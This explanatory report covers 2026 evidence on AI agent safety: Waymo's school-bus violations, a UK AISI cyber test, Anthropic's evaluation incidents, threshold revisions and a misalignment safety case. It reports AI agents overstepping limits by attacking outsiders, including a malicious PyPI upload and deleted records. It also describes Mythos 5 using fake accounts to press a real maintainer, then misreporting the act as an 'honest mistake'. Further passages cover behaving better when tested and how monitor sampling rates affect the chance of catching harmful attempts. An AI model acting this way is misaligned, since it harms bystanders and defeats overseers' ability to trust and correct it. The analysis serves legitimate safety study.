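The violations continued, and by January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23 (Education Week, 2026). One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

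Two months earlier, CleanTechnica (2025) had reported that an outside audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD found Waymo's remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The audit covered training and procedures, which can be sound even if an individual answer is wrong. But the incident shows that testing only the software before release is not enough when the car acts on advice from people.

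In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the agency's filing, which conceals the total number of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the update, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become rarer per mile. Outsiders would need the total and the mileage to tell whether they had. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a finding.

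### What language-model agents lack

Waymo can keep its cars out of a city, off freeways or out of dense fog until it has evidence for those conditions. An agent that reads web pages or email can encounter almost any text, including prompt injections. Its deployer can restrict which sites and tools it uses, but what it reads will still vary far more than the conditions on a set of approved streets.

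Driving also has a human baseline, built from decades of police reports and estimates of miles driven. Utah's office had no comparable record of how carefully clinicians review ordinary renewals, so it couldn't say how good an agent had to be to match them. For many office tasks, nobody counts human errors.

A federal order requires Waymo to report its crashes, including minor ones, and researchers can use the reports to check its claims. Anthropic has no comparable duty to report every attack that succeeds against Claude in Chrome. Even Waymo's crash reports would not have included its school bus violations, since there were no collisions. The Austin school district found those violations because it had its own cameras. Few people affected by an office agent's mistakes have an independent record of what it did.

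Finally, Waymo can use data from earlier releases to judge a new one if the car still behaves similarly. A language-model agent, however, may get an entirely new model at once, and results from the old model may be of little use in judging the new one. Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, succeeded far more often against one Claude model than against a newer one. Even a much smaller change, to how Waymo's software predicted what others on the road would do, caused the school-bus fault.

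## The UK AI Security Institute test of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to measure how well models could hack. The institute left the internet connection on, and the agent attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Waymo's road tests also expose outsiders to some risk, but testers can confine a software agent to simulated computers. The institute also learned what Mythos 5 would do to complete a task. Anthropic had released the model to selected organisations in June, so this finding could affect only later decisions.

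### Three days on the live internet

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total on two such networks. It switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to see the models' full ability, and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It did not specifically tell the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in other ways.

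In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means and instead submitted malicious code to a public software project. It used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept the code. When a reviewer objected, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

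The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents live, so some of their actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. UK AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. It published its account on 4 August. It has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

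The institute found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. But the institute acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents built on what another had left. If they had been, the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be roughly 11 to 35 percent.

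Faulty instructions may have raised the rate. In some runs, they barred agents from the network needed for the intended solution, and UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But some agents acted against outsiders even when the task was solvable as intended.

### Incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems during three other cyber evaluations, all built by an outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

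In September Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

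These evaluations did more damage than UK AISI's. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Other developers, including OpenAI, have disclosed similar incidents.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

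### Replaying the attack

UK AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with different information. During long tasks, software condenses the agent's record into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers made a summary of the record up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real.

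The agent could take up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. Each model had 25 trials at each even number of clarifications from zero to 16, or 225 in total.

The clarifications didn't lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in 25 of 25 trials. If its true rate were below 89 percent, this result would occur less than one time in twenty.

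An explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks much more than facts about the victim did, to 3 in 25 (12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 31 percent). That rate is still high for such a clear instruction, but the instruction appeared only in the summary, and Mythos 5 might have given more weight to one from the user.

These trials began with the attack already under way, so they can't show how often Mythos 5 would start one. To measure that, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 other simulated scenarios, in which the agent had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

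| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
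| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. UK AISI had measured 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they compared, but neither result is a good estimate of how often a model would attack in real use.

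### Asking a model what it would do

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the situation in the edited summaries instead of letting it continue the task. Once a summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task from such summaries, it attacked. Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

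The size of this gap depends on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A company that tests an agent by asking what it would do could therefore approve an agent that does the opposite. Mythos 5 would mostly have passed such a test on the fully clarified summaries, but it attacked in every trial. Questions are still an easy first check of whether a model can recognise a harm, and a model that can't probably shouldn't get the task. A correct answer is not a good reason to release the model, because only a trial tests whether it acts on that knowledge.

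Asking models about their past conduct is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an earlier UK AISI test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when the testers asked.

When Mythos 5 did say that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. For example, it cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers use one. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a legitimate exercise would never target one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments, all of which favoured continuing the attack, and called this motivated reasoning.

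An honest mistake could produce some of the same pattern. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation will tend to misread ambiguous evidence as signs of one. Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw single results from the PyPI incident without the preceding context. But those copies also lacked the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motive.

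The replays are better evidence that an honest mistake did not cause the attack. If it had, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attack rate. Some attacks may have involved no excuse, since the models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the replays in which they attacked.

### Better behaviour, or better behaviour when watched

The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. This evaluation awareness could make a model behave better in tests than in use. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

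An invented example shows how much suspecting a test could affect a model's score. One model attacks in 30 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99 percent of runs, it will score 0.3 percent, the same as a model that attacks in 0.3 percent of runs whether or not it suspects a test.

Researchers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of UK AISI's scenarios. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers included a test of alignment. The model may have had some of that suspicion during the task without writing it down, and the question may have prompted some of it.

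Another method is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that about 29 percent of transcripts had signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test. Such signs don't show that suspicion changed what the model did.

A correlation between awareness of being tested and restraint does not show that the awareness causes the restraint. A model may refuse because an act is harmful and also mention that the situation looks like a test. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

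A more direct experiment is to vary only what the model is told about being watched. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. That experiment measured answers, so a similar one that measured the attack rates of newer models would be more informative.

Anthropic also tested adding more alignment exercises to training, and the model's biased reasoning decreased on a separate evaluation. This supports the view that the improvement is real, unless the exercises also taught the model to recognise tests.

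More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, but it's still unclear whether models behave well because they suspect a test. In 2025 UK AISI tested Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, in simulated scenarios. It found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, and the Opus version mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. In 2026 UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 either, but again couldn't rule out evaluation awareness as the reason.

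The July test was realistic because the agents were on the real internet. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but it means that UK AISI compares newer models in simulations they may identify as fake. For instance, 89 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs contained statements that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said so while attacking a real person. Harmless behaviour deserves less weight. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would put the rate of such attempts below about 1 percent if the runs were independent, or 3 percent if the three runs of each scenario always had the same outcome. Neither bound applies to situations that the model doesn't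 think are tests.

### Anthropic's diagnosis and changes

Anthropic attributed its incidents to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It suspected that training had contributed, because a model can earn rewards in some training tasks by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The model before this training and several released models misbehaved less.

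The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such attacks, but it does not show that this happened with Mythos 5. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause and that biased reasoning had not become more common during its training runs. Järviniemi and colleagues still suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they acknowledge their evidence is indirect.

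Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside partners and later resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, partners should keep agents off the internet by default, check that each task is solvable, and monitor runs live. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access.

UK AISI's replays support using both instructions and isolation. An explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, but Mythos 5 violated it in 3 of 25 trials. If every test includes a prohibition, testers will learn little about how an agent behaves when its user forgets to give one, so they also need to run some simulations without it.

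METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently and is also reviewing UK AISI's. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### What the release assessment missed

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it represented these actions as transgressive. The company had therefore seen this type of behaviour, but it later wrote that its pre-release testing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

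In the assessment, Anthropic also rated Mythos 5 as behaving about as well as Opus 4.8 and as better aligned than other developers' models. But in UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 4.8 or any of the OpenAI models. The overall rating was a poor guide to this behaviour, though it may still have been fair across everything Anthropic tested.

UK AISI stresses that it tested configurations not commercially available. Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, comes with classifiers that Anthropic says would have blocked all three incidents it reported on 30 July. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

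The July test is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 would attack a software project. It is stronger evidence of how the underlying model treats warnings that conflict with a task, and a classifier for hacking doesn't change how the model treats them. In a business simulation, for example, Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing after earlier describing it as unethical.

The test is more relevant to organisations that use Mythos 5 itself. The model is available by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that it comes without Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack, but security work can involve similar tasks. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for these organisations.

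## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The July test measured how agents behave. Anthropic also has to judge how capable they are, including at AI research. If agents could do most of the work of improving AI, each generation could help build the next one sooner, and safeguards might not keep up. Anthropic has therefore set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for more safeguards and assessment. It used to rely on tests to show that its models were below this level, but when the models began to pass the tests, it turned to the judgement of its staff.

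### What the policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It sets thresholds for AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and gives the measures Anthropic believes each threshold calls for.

Since February 2026 the policy has also required a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers every model the public can use and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. It also explains whether Anthropic thinks a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the report and decide how it affects development and deployment. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints some of the directors.

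The February edition also changed what Anthropic must do when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier editions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turns the strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the change means a model can cross the threshold and still be deployed.

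The clearest consequence of a model crossing the threshold is outside review. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a Risk Report that covers such a model and withholds important information must go to at least one external reviewer, who sees a nearly complete copy and publishes an assessment. Anthropic also plans to log and analyse all critical work on AI development and to pursue unusually ambitious security research. It promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor and can't yet argue strongly that the risk is contained.

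### How the definition changed

Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times. The table leaves out a revision in April 2026, which the company described as mostly a clarification.

| In force from | Threshold for automating AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
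| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |

In the July version, a cost is competitive if it is within a factor of five of the human cost. The test of pace requires progress at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

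In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as productive, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace means making two years' gains in one, or 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, the algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers would therefore have to do much more than double their output to double the overall pace.

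### A survey of 16 employees

Tests on research tasks can show that a model is far below the threshold, because a model that can't finish an afternoon's programming can't replace a programmer. Success is harder to interpret, because choosing what to study and noticing that a result looks wrong are difficult to turn into tasks with a checkable answer. A model may therefore pass every test and still be unable to do the job. Once a model scores near the maximum, the tests can neither rule out nor confirm that it has reached the threshold.

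By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

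Eleven of the sixteen participants answered "unlikely." Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one unknown.

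The larger weakness was that the lowest answer option included chances as high as 40 percent. If all 16 employees had given that estimate, Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure.

The survey also made low answers more likely. Employees could read in its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide on stricter safeguards, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so this follow-up could move the result in only one direction, like the second physician's review in Utah. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge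 AI's effect on their work, because of its experience with randomised trials of programmers.

Even a perfect survey would have left the argument incomplete, because the question matched a threshold from March 2025, full automation of entry-level research, while the February threshold concerned the pace of progress. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without fully replacing researchers, for example by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

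METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, but agreed with the claim. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model doing so. This evidence is better than the survey, but it came after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the release decision. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

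### An estimate just below two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It covered models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the outside tester METR, also reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

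Without useful tests, the main question became how much faster Anthropic's research was moving. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company as saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. One sign of the change was the amount of code. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

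Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, has argued that an eightfold increase in code doesn't mean an eightfold increase in research. If a researcher spends half of each week programming, instant programming would at most double what they get done, unless they can change the rest of their work. They may also write code that wasn't worth writing when it took longer.

The private version of the report expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

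METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether the threshold counts as met in such a case depends on what Anthropic has to do when it isn't sure. Its 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and an estimate just below 2 would probably have failed that standard. Under the July 2026 policy, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. This change matters more in a borderline case than the exact definition of progress.

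### METR's assessment of the speed-up

METR also made its own estimate of the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

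The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of this score since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
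| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row is a better guide, because METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, which are the kind that benchmarks measure best. Not every member of METR's team shared that judgement.

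METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

That conclusion depends on how one reads the rule. If progress is twice the old rate and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.7. The rule requires a doubling compared with the rate expected without significant help from AI, so on a literal reading Anthropic would still be below the threshold. But the rule also includes the condition that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would be redundant if AI had to account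 for all of it. Cotra's reading fits that condition better.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the rule refers to the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. If the fastest sustained rate was 20 percent higher than the one METR used, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

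The assessment also includes staff opinion, but METR gave it little weight. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That may be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In Anthropic's example, algorithms had to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally, so a threefold improvement from labour alone requires 3², or nine, times as much labour. If labour counted for only a third, the figure would be 3³, or 27. The polls are therefore not enough to determine whether the overall pace has doubled.

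### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

This is a serious reason, because an account of how Anthropic accelerated its research would be useful to its competitors, and if rapid progress is the danger, publishing it could make the danger worse. But withholding the account means that outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate or judge whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same conclusion.

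Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

METR's conclusion is also a judgement, but it is much better evidence than the February survey. METR combined several kinds of data, gave a range wide enough to allow for its conclusion about the threshold being wrong, and did not need to reach a particular answer. But its review of the July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, when Anthropic was already using newer models.

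### Whether a revised rule can bind

Anthropic had good reasons to revise the February definition, which didn't specify how to measure "two years of 2018–2024 progress" or how to establish what a model "could" do. The July version defines a doubling with a numerical example and compares observed rates. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

The main reason Anthropic gave for the July change was that AI could double the pace of progress without progress accelerating. If new ideas became harder to find, progress might fall by half without AI but stay at its old rate with it. The pace would then be twice what it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement.

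Faster progress is one danger, but some of the safeguards address another. The policy warns that AI systems at this level may do much of the research behind Anthropic's risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. In the example, AI is responsible for half of all progress, so close monitoring and outside review would be worth having even though the pace hasn't changed.

The timing is also a reason for suspicion. The new definition took effect on 8 July, a week before the date at which the August report assessed the models, and Anthropic's private estimate for those models was just below two. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold. It's also unclear whether the models would have crossed it under the February wording, which used a different baseline, because nobody has published the comparison.

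The revision of another threshold strengthens the objection. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old threshold, but the comparison isn't exact because the old version required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and the new one includes damage on a similar scale.

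Anthropic publishes every revision with its reasons, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), who was at first sceptical of the reports, credits the company with disclosing alarming information that it didn't have to reveal. Without these documents, outsiders could not have made the objection. But publication only lets others see that a rule has changed, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer both propose the changes and decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

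Anthropic could keep the benefits of revising its definitions and make the rule harder to evade by applying each new definition only from the following report, or by reporting results under both the old and new definitions for one cycle. It could also count the threshold as crossed whenever an estimate's range includes it. This would add little burden, since crossing the threshold mainly triggers monitoring, security work and outside review, and doesn't require a pause.

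Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in early November, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so a firm forecast would be enough to meet the threshold. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

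## Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

The August 2026 Risk Report also contains a safety case, with eight main claims, that misalignment in Anthropic's models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The most capable models it covers are Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic considers eight ways that a model with broad access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later. The model might hold back effort on safety research, hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, poison its successors' training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Two of the eight concern other AI developers and governments.

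Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it is unethical, illegal or contrary to the constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). This definition excludes honest mistakes, so Anthropic's argument doesn't cover a model that wrecks a system through incompetence, however much damage it does. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out too much, because the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was mostly incidental.

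Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that testers could miss them. For each part of the risk, Anthropic multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

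| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Included in expected harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |

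Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment somebody engineers on purpose is low.

The multiplication is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so the conclusion depends on the evidence for each factor. Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. A model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and it would then behave well in every test and badly in much of its real work.

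### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 isn't in the table because it doesn't estimate any of the factors. The claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. A model with such capabilities could plan without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, disguise a harmful action, or misbehave only when it wouldn't be caught. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at these things in evaluations.

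The other claims depend on Claim 1 because they rest mostly on what Anthropic hasn't seen. For Claim 3, Anthropic argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and that its alignment assessment would probably have found any in the new models. Neither point is reassuring if a model can hide its misalignment. The case for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because rarer behaviour is easier to miss. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

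Claim 5 depends on Claim 1 through monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try more than once to do serious damage, that some attempts would happen where it monitors, and that it would notice at least one in time. According to ai.rud.is, one of its two main monitors reads 25 percent of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of most other internal traffic that involves tools. Suppose this monitor recognises 80 percent of the harmful attempts it reads. A coding agent that makes ten attempts then has an 89 percent chance of being caught, while an agent in the thinly sampled traffic has a chance below 2 percent. (The second monitor covers more traffic but reads only what the model writes, without the prompt.)

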